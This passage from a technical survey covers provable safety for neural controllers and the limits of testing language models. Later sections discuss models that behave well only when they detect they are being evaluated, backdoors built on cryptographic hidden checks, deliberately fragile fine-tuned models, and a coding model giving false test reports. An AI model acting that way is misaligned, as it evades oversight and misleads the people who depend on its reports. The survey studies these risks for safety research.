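Here $\ell_U$ is a lower bound on $B$ over all unsafe states, $u_I$ is an upper bound on $B$ over all starting states, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The last sum is over small regions that together contain every state where $B$ is zero. The program finds these regions by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding parts where $B$ cannot be zero. For each remaining region, $u_i$ is an upper bound on the rate of change of $B$. If $L=0$, all three conditions hold and the system is safe, whereas zero loss on ordinary training examples would not prove safety.

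One of their test systems is simple enough to check by hand. A point starts at a height between 2.7 and 3.3 and moves straight up at a speed equal to its height. The unsafe regions lie between heights 0.7 and 2.3. If $B$ is 3 minus the height, $B$ is 0.3 at the lowest starting height, so the loss is 0.3. If training lowers the constant from 3 to 2.5, $B$ is at least 0.2 in the unsafe regions and at most −0.2 at the start. $B$ is zero at height 2.5, where it falls at a rate of 2.5. The loss is then zero for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.2. The proof covers the point only while it is inside a stated box, which ends at height 4.

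Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotopes, which record when two values depend on the same input, to get tighter bounds than interval arithmetic gives. In the example with $f$, write $x=0.5+0.5\beta$ with $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The two terms are $2+\beta$ and $0.5+0.5\beta$, and their difference is $1.5+0.5\beta$, which gives the exact range of 1 to 2. Zonotope bounds are no longer exact when a unit switches on or off within the range.

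No theorem shows that training will reach zero loss. Training reached it in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks, but with settings chosen for each benchmark. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the settings on three benchmarks, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. On a system with exponential terms, a linear $B$ never succeeded, and a network with two hidden layers succeeded in 0% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the program split the state space. On a linear system with four state variables, a linear $B$ always succeeded, but the two larger networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs. Training therefore doesn't necessarily find a certificate more often when the network can represent more of them.

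The systems had two to nine state variables. $B$ was a single linear layer for eight of the 13 systems, including the one with nine variables. The largest certificate had about 50 parameters.

### Projecting the weights onto a safe family

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, do train the controller itself. They rely on a ReLU network being piecewise linear, so that it applies a control rule of the form $u=Kx+b$ on each of finitely many regions. Their method has five steps.

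1. Divide the possible states into cells and the possible control rules into groups.
2. For each cell and each group of rules, compute an outer bound on where the system can be one step later.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which each group of rules might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until there are no new cells to mark.
4. For each remaining cell, choose a group of rules that keeps the system within the remaining cells, and train a small network for that cell.
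5. Change the last layer's weights as little as possible so that every rule the network applies in the cell belongs to the chosen group.

The last step is the projection. Changing only the last layer leaves the linear regions where they are, so the projection is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Suppose a trolley at position $x$ moves to $x+u$, with a wall just beyond position 1. In the cell from 0.8 to 1, the safe group contains the rules $u=kx+b$ with $k$ between −0.5 and 0 and $b$ between −0.2 and 0. Training produces $u=0.5x-0.3$, which would take the trolley from 1 to 1.2, through the wall. The projection changes the rule to $u=-0.2$, so the trolley backs away from the wall. But a trolley at 0.9 that should go to 0.95 now moves to 0.7.

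Sun and Shoukry prove that a projected controller that starts in any of the remaining cells never hits an obstacle, whatever data and training method produced its weights. Whether it reaches its goal still depends on the data and the training. The proof also assumes that the projection has a solution. There is none if, for example, the safe group requires $k$ to be between −0.5 and −0.1 but all the hidden units are off throughout the cell, because the output is then constant whatever the last-layer weights are. The developer would then have to retrain that network or choose another group.

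Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated robot with three state variables, its two coordinates and its heading. They used two workspaces, one divided into 552 cells and the other into 904. Each safe cell had its own network with four hidden neurons and 21 parameters, for a total of about 8,400 trained parameters in the first workspace and 13,300 in the second. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, the largest with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For each of these, they found starting points that led to a collision, while the projected controllers avoided the obstacles from the same points.

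They also ran a projected controller on a small real vehicle. To allow for errors in the model's equations, they added a bounded disturbance, so the proof applies to the real vehicle only if the errors stay within that bound. The method scales badly with the number of state variables. In a separate test, the number of cells doubled with each additional variable, from 69 for two variables to 17,664 for ten. At that rate, 100 variables would need about $2\times10^{31}$ cells.

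Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, criticise this method for relying on sufficient data. The objection is fair for reaching the goal but mostly not for safety, because the projection applies to whatever network training produces. Their method computes interval bounds on where a robot can be one step later, and adds a penalty to the loss for any overlap between those bounds and unsafe states. It splits only the cells where this overlap is too large. If training can't remove the overlap, its size still limits how far a step can go into the unsafe states.

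One of their formulas for this limit is wrong because the proof treats a squared distance as a distance. For a robot that extends 3 metres from its centre, with cells 0.1 metres and 0.1 radians wide, the formula gives a limit of 0.37 metres on how far the robot can stick out of the permitted area. But a long, thin robot could stick out by 0.44 metres.

### A learned region that the system never leaves

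A simulation of a controller lasts a finite time, so it can't show that the system stays safe forever. One way to prove this is to find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) train a second network to describe such a set for a given controller. The set consists of all states where the second network's output is zero or higher. A solver then looks for counterexamples to the claims that no step leads out of the set, that the set contains all the starting states, and that it contains no unsafe state. Any counterexample is added to the training data, and the second network is trained again. If the solver proves that there are no counterexamples, the set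 is a valid certificate.

For example, suppose a controller moves a system from $x$ to $-0.5x$. The system starts between 0 and 0.6, and states 1.2 or more from zero are unsafe. The set from 0 to 1 contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, but the step from 1 leads to −0.5, outside the set. After retraining, the candidate might be the set from −0.5 to 1. Every step from this set leads to between −0.5 and 0.25, so the set passes all three checks.

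The controllers in the paper are Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random from a probability distribution. With normally distributed weights, there is usually some small chance of an unsafe action. The certificate therefore covers only weights within a chosen distance of their averages, and the controller must reject all other draws. In one case, that distance was half a standard deviation. If that controller's 65 weights are independent and normal, only about one draw in $10^{27}$ has all of them in that range, so the certified controller is much less random than the original.

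Lechner and colleagues tested six controllers with 16 hidden neurons each, two for each of three tasks with two or three state variables. The networks that described the sets had 12 or 32 hidden neurons. Without retraining on counterexamples, the search succeeded for one controller. With retraining, it succeeded for four, and for all six when the data also included simulated runs from random states. If the search runs out of time, the algorithm returns "Unsafe", which means only that it found no proof. Lechner and colleagues do not offer a method for proving that a controller is unsafe, and leave this to future work.

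### Guaranteed success and certified results

A training guarantee would show that a procedure ends with a safe model. The theorems about barrier certificates and learned invariant sets show only that the result is safe if the procedure ends successfully. Weight projection comes closer to a training guarantee, because every run is safe if the projection has a solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller performs its task.

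| Design | What success proves | What can still fail | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based loss | A fixed system never enters the unsafe region | The loss may never reach zero | Nine state variables |
| Weight projection | The controller never hits an obstacle | The projection may have no solution, or the controller may miss its goal | Three state variables for a trained controller |
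| Learned invariant set | The controller stays safe forever, for the permitted weights | The search may run out of time | Three state variables |

For safety, certifying a trained network can be as good as guaranteeing that training will succeed. A developer who refuses to use an uncertified network loses only time when training fails. If each run has a 40% chance of success, ten independent runs all fail only 0.6% of the time. The certificate is valid however training produced it, so the developer doesn't need a theorem about Adam, the width of the network or the shape of the loss. But if no network of the chosen size can serve as a certificate, or the bounds are too loose, every run will fail, and the developer may not know why.

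### What language models lack

A certificate for a language model would first need a formal statement of the behaviour, which nobody has for refusing harmful requests. Honest test reporting could be defined formally if the coding model entered the number of failed tests in a form. The certificate would then cover that number but not anything the model writes in its own words.

The proof also needs a bounded set of inputs. According to Kranzlmüller and colleagues, earlier work on training with sets of inputs mainly tried to make classifiers robust. In that work, each set can be a small region around a known example, and the proof doesn't extend outside these regions. A language model has to handle texts that nobody has listed. Because there are finitely many texts up to a fixed length, a box in the space of numbers that represent tokens can contain them all. But almost every point in that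 box corresponds to no text, and the proof would have to cover those points too. If the model acts as an agent, the proof would also need a model of how users and other software respond, in place of a robot's equations of motion.

Finally, the bounds have to stay tight in a network with billions of parameters. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and weights of $\pm1/\sqrt{1000}$, interval arithmetic multiplies the width of a range by about 32 at each layer. Even if every ReLU then halves the width, ten layers make the range about $10^{12}$ times as wide. Training on the bounds, as in set-based training, can favour weights that keep them tighter, but Kranzlmüller and colleagues showed this only for tiny networks. Exact solvers avoid loose bounds but have to account for which ReLU units are on and which are off. There are up to 65,536 such patterns for 16 units and up to about $10^{301}$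 for 1,000. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but Lechner and colleagues expect scale to be a problem for any method of verifying neural networks, particularly when the network is part of a feedback loop. Until these bounds improve, developers of large models have to rely on weaker evidence, such as statistical tests.

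## Whether the conditions can be tested in a large model

A theorem about training helps with a particular model only if we can check that the model meets the theorem's conditions. For some simple learners, the training algorithm can check the conditions itself. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced this idea, called testable learning, in 2023. The algorithm tests whether its data have the properties its guarantee needs, then either returns a model with the guarantee or declines to return one. The definition also requires the algorithm to accept, with high probability, data that have those properties, because otherwise an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always declining.

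### Algorithms that check for distribution shift

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) extends the idea to models that are given new kinds of input. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the distribution on which the model will be used. For the coding model, these would be session logs with the right answers and customers' logs without them. The learner must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\kappa$.

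- Soundness: if it accepts, the model it returns has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the inputs in use.
- Completeness: if the inputs in use have the same distribution as those in training, it accepts.

The definition allows the inputs in use to differ in any way from those in training, but it assumes that some function in the model class gives the right answer on both.

The earlier linear model with two inputs shows how unlabelled data can help. In training, a failed test ($x_1$) and the word "FAILED" in the last line ($x_2$) always agreed, so the average of $x_1x_2$ was 1. If they disagree in 5% of customers' logs, the average falls to 0.9, which the learner can calculate without labels. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ were identical on the training data, but their average squared difference on these logs is $2-2\times0.9=0.2$. The learner can't determine which is right, so it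 should decline.

Klivans and colleagues generalise this calculation. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. If the inputs have the same moments in use as in training, polynomials that nearly agree on one distribution also nearly agree on the other. This gives efficient learners for several simple classes, such as decision trees on random bits. But the computation needed rises steeply with the degree. With 1,000 input features, there are about 42 billion moments of degree four or lower.

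If no function in the class is right on both distributions, the guarantee weakens because the error bound includes a multiple of the lowest total error that any one function has across the two. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term. Measuring that error requires right answers from actual use. Suppose exit code 1 means a failed test in the training logs but only a warning in a customer's logs. If the two sets of logs look the same, the learner accepts the customer's logs, and the model then reports failures that never happened.

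Checking for distribution shift can also take much longer than learning. Known algorithms learn convex sets in $d$ dimensions in time of about $2^{\sqrt d}$ when the distribution stays the same, but every learner that tests for shift needs time of about $2^d$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. For $d=100$, that is about a thousand steps compared with $10^{30}$.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The table shows the part of the running time that grows as the allowed excess error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

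| Network | Growth in running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| A single ReLU unit | $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Sigmoid units, $t$ layers | $2^{O((\log(1/\varepsilon))^{t-1})}$ |
| Any activations of bounded slope, $t$ layers, $k$ units in the first | $2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon)}$ |

These results assume that the training inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, that their moments don't grow too quickly, and that the labels and the network's other parameters are bounded. For ten layers, 1,000 units and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the last exponent is about 160 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A faster method may exist, but a transformer would still be outside all four classes, because attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. The algorithm also fits a polynomial with a kernel method instead of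 training a network by gradient descent, so the guarantee covers that polynomial and would not transfer to a network trained in the usual way.

The same approach works for separability. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for testing whether a flat boundary separates two kinds of points. It returns yes, no or undecided. A yes or no is reliable for every distribution, and the result is rarely undecided if the points have a standard normal distribution. In $n$ dimensions the algorithm needs on the order of $n^{2/3}$ labels, whereas learning the boundary takes on the order of $n$. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this is 256 against 4,096, ignoring constants. However, the algorithm needs labels for points it selects itself, and most points in that space correspond to no text that anyone could label. The saving would also hardly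 matter to a developer, who can get a few thousand labelled sessions. It is simpler to train a linear classifier on the hidden states and measure its errors on fresh sessions.

### What random tests can rule out

For a trained language model, the usual evidence is a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $m$ tests is

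$$(1-p)^m\approx e^{-pm}.$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $m$ trials is below 5% when the failure rate $p$ exceeds $\ln(20)/m$, or about $3/m$. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million sessions.

Suppose the coding model always gives a false report in one context, which occurs in one session in 100,000. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 tests includes this context. On average, it would first appear after 100,000 tests, and a developer would need to run about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In a product with a million sessions a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

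These bounds apply to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of it and the model doesn't behave differently when tested. If a model recognises 99% of the 10,000 tests as tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 100 or so are evidence of how it behaves in sessions it doesn't take for tests. The bound for such sessions is then about 3%.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this concern as a theorem. It defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with being tested, whether through strategy or fragility. Finite tests of such a model can show only that its policy belongs to a class of policies that all comply under test conditions. The theorem assumes that the possible policies include some that agree on everything the tests observe but differ elsewhere. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B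 to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and the model behaved differently when the signal was only implicit.

The theorem counts a model as verified only if exactly one hypothesis about it fits the evidence. A developer needs only that every policy that fits the evidence is safe, or that the unsafe ones are very unlikely to result from training. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests still give information about specific failures and about behaviour under the tested conditions.

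### Lower bounds for passive and adaptive testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate of the harm rate can be. The unsafe model in these theorems behaves exactly like a safe one except in certain contexts, which have probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. Let $L$ be the difference between the average harm in those contexts and elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester draws $m$ random inputs from the test distribution. Whatever formula turns the results into an estimate, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

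$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, $\delta=10\%$, $L=1$ and 10,000 tests, this bound is 2.3 percentage points. The proof compares two models that give identical test results about 90% of the time, although one causes no harm in use and the other causes harm in 10% of sessions. Identical results lead to the same estimate for both models, so the two errors must add up to at least ten points. Applying this argument directly gives a bound twice as high, 4.5 points.

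The damage comes from the gap between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the developer tested on a fair sample of real sessions, the bad contexts would make up 10% of the tests and would almost certainly appear within the first hundred. A large gap can arise without malice, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. The audits that missed the cybersecurity failures of 2026 had a similar gap because they included no relevant exercises.

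An adaptive tester chooses each input in light of earlier results, and can look for trouble deliberately. The bound for adaptive testers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which is about two in a million with the same numbers. It is so small because the theorem scatters the bad contexts at random, and contexts placed this way are, on average, no more common in use than in testing. The theorem does show that clever searching can't find randomly scattered contexts any faster. But real failures often resemble one another, so a tester who finds one can look for others nearby.

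A third theorem shows that the large gap returns if certain cryptographic functions are hard to invert. The model has a hidden check on its inputs. Whoever controls the inputs in use holds a secret key, and the testers have neither the key nor any way to run the check separately. Such a model can misbehave on every input in use, while no efficient tester can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling it from a safe model. This describes deliberate sabotage by someone who can both build the check into the model and control what customers send it. Srivastava says these worst cases don't imply that typical trained models contain such contexts.

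### Why a clean test does not cover the next update

Even a test of every possible input could not establish the condition that a model stays aligned after a further update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, call a model aligned if it never gives any response on a forbidden list. They call it robust to a set of update data if this remains true after a single gradient step on those data, whatever the step size. By their theorem, for any robust network there is another that gives the same output on every input but produces a chosen forbidden response after one step, so no black-box test can tell the two apart.

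A gradient update depends on a model's parameters, and different parameters can compute the same function. In the toy network $f(x)=abx$, both $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give $f(x)=x$. After one gradient step of size 0.01 on the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(1)-1.1)^2$, the first network's output at $x=1$ rises from 1 to 1.002, while the second's rises from 1 to 1.100.

The proof covers a simplified network with a numerical output and squared loss, and an update that changes only the last two linear layers. The network must make some error on the update data, and the forbidden input must share some features with that data. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden responses that can be hidden this way may grow in proportion to the number of hidden units.

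Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to be fragile in this way. The table shows the share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after a single training step on harmless data.

| Model | Before | After general instructions | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
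| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

The fragile models passed the first test but failed badly after an update on the kind of data used to make them fragile. An update on maths problems affected them far less. Bakman and colleagues describe the ordinary models as stable. That description fits Llama better than Mistral, whose score fell by 6.6 points after one update on maths problems. The researchers leave open whether extreme fragility arises in normal training.

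The definition of robustness is also very strict, since it covers every step size. The ordinary Mistral-7B broke down completely after one step of size 0.001, so perhaps no practical model is robust in this sense. A developer who knows the next update can avoid the problem by applying it to a copy of the model and testing the copy. A company that releases its model's parameters can't do this if it doesn't know what data others will use.

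### The argument from Littlestone's dimension

A different argument is that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes an aligned model will make. It uses the Littlestone dimension of a class of rules. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner in a series of yes-or-no predictions, when some rule in the class must fit every answer. Suppose a log has seven lines, and either none of them records a failure or every line from some unknown point onwards does, which gives eight possible rules. The opponent asks whether the middle line records a failure, declares the learner's answer wrong, and repeats this on the lines that are still undecided. The opponent can force three mistakes this way, so the dimension is 3.

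*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes a model's response to a forbidden request as a series of predictions about whether the next token belongs to the safest response. The worst-case number of mistakes is then at least the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved, assuming a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension within a constant factor, even when the whole class is written out as a table. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable, and that this also hinders attackers, who can't compute the dimension either.

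The hardness theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it covers the worst case over all classes, and no one has shown that safe responses form a hard one. The dimension also describes the best possible learner against the worst possible series, whereas a developer wants to know how often one trained model misbehaves, which sampling can estimate. An upper limit on the dimension is also easy to calculate. A class of a million responses has a dimension of at most 19, because each forced mistake can leave at most half of the class. Attackers don't need the dimension either, since they can try prompts and see which ones work.

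### What access to a model's internals adds

A tester who can read a model's parameters and hidden states has more options. For the update theorem, access to the parameters clearly helps, because the twins' parameters differ and the tester can use them to simulate a proposed update.

For rare contexts, Srivastava offers a theorem about probes, which are small classifiers that read the hidden states and flag when the model is in a bad context. The quality $\gamma$ of a probe is the share of bad contexts it flags plus the share of other contexts it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A probe that is right 95% of the time in both cases has $\gamma=0.9$. According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the harm rate to within $r$, with failure probability $\eta$, from

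$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from actual use and as many from testing. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 1.2 million of each.

The theorem assumes that the tester has samples from actual use, can score the harm in them, and knows the probe's accuracy. With those scores, a plain average of about 18,000 samples gives the same precision without any probe. The proof also contains an error in its formula for the harm in each context, which ignores how often the probe gives each answer. Suppose bad contexts make up 1% of use and always cause harm, while the others never do. With the 95% probe and unlimited data, the formula gives a harm rate of −0.7% instead of 1%.

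A probe could still help during use by flagging a bad context before the model acts. But measuring its accuracy requires known examples of bad contexts, which the black-box tester failed to find.

### Singular learning theory as a test

UK AISI has placed some of its hopes in singular learning theory, which describes a model's internals through the shape of the loss around its trained parameters. The theory's main quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a minimum, the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For a single parameter $w$ with loss $w^2$, this volume is an interval of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For the flatter loss $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. A lower coefficient means a broader basin, which in the theory corresponds to a simpler solution.

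Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why this might matter for alignment. In Bayesian inference, which weights all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, the relative weight of a region around a solution after $n$ examples is approximately

$$e^{-n\ell}\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's loss per example. A simple but wrong solution can therefore outweigh a complex but right one that fits the data better. Suppose the wrong solution has a loss that is higher by 0.001 and a coefficient of 100, against 150 for the right one. Bayesian inference then prefers the wrong solution until there are about 670,000 examples.

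Researchers can estimate the coefficient in trained networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite several studies in which the theory was a useful guide to how internal structure develops, including in small language models. They present as a hypothesis the stronger claim that the theory can predict which of two behaviours a training run will produce. The theory is about Bayesian inference, and SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that Bayesian inference favours.

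Even an exact measurement of the coefficient $\lambda$ would not show whether a model detects a failed test that the last line doesn't mention. In the earlier linear model, every choice of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits the training data perfectly and has $\lambda=1/2$, but only some of the resulting models detect such a failure.

### Conditions that a developer could measure

Coverage and reward variance are the easiest conditions to measure, because a developer only has to sample several responses to each prompt and score them. However, small samples can miss rare responses. If the base model writes an honest report 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 samples will contain none, and the reward will then seem not to vary. Training also changes the model, so the developer has to repeat the measurements during the run. High reward variance doesn't show that the reward is correct,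 since a reward that favours false reports can vary just as much.

Separability has the same timing problem. A linear classifier may do poorly at separating honest from false reports using the base model's hidden states, but do well once training has changed those states.

| Condition | What a developer could measure | Measured in language models? | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
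| Realisability (the network can represent the behaviour) | Whether any model of the same design and size shows the behaviour on a list of inputs | Yes, on finite test sets | Necessary; one success proves it for those inputs only |
| Separability | Errors and margin of a linear classifier on the hidden states; similarity of the two responses in each preference pair | Yes, for a few behaviours and mostly small models | Necessary for a perfect fit if training changes only the last layer; otherwise indicative |
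| Coverage | Share of sampled responses that show the behaviour, for each kind of prompt | Yes | Necessary in practice for policy gradients but not for SFT; not sufficient |
| Reward variance | Spread of rewards across several responses to the same prompt | Yes, including in GPT-2 and T5-base | Necessary for a useful policy gradient on that prompt; not sufficient |
| Carry-over to new situations | Results on held-out tests; differences between inputs in training and in use | Held-out tests, yes; the proven shift testers described here cover only much simpler models | Held-out tests are indicative; acceptance by a proven tester is sufficient for a low average error if its assumptions hold |
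| Persistence after later training | Behaviour of a copy after the planned update | Yes, mainly after short fine-tuning runs | Passing is necessary for that update and only indicative for others |
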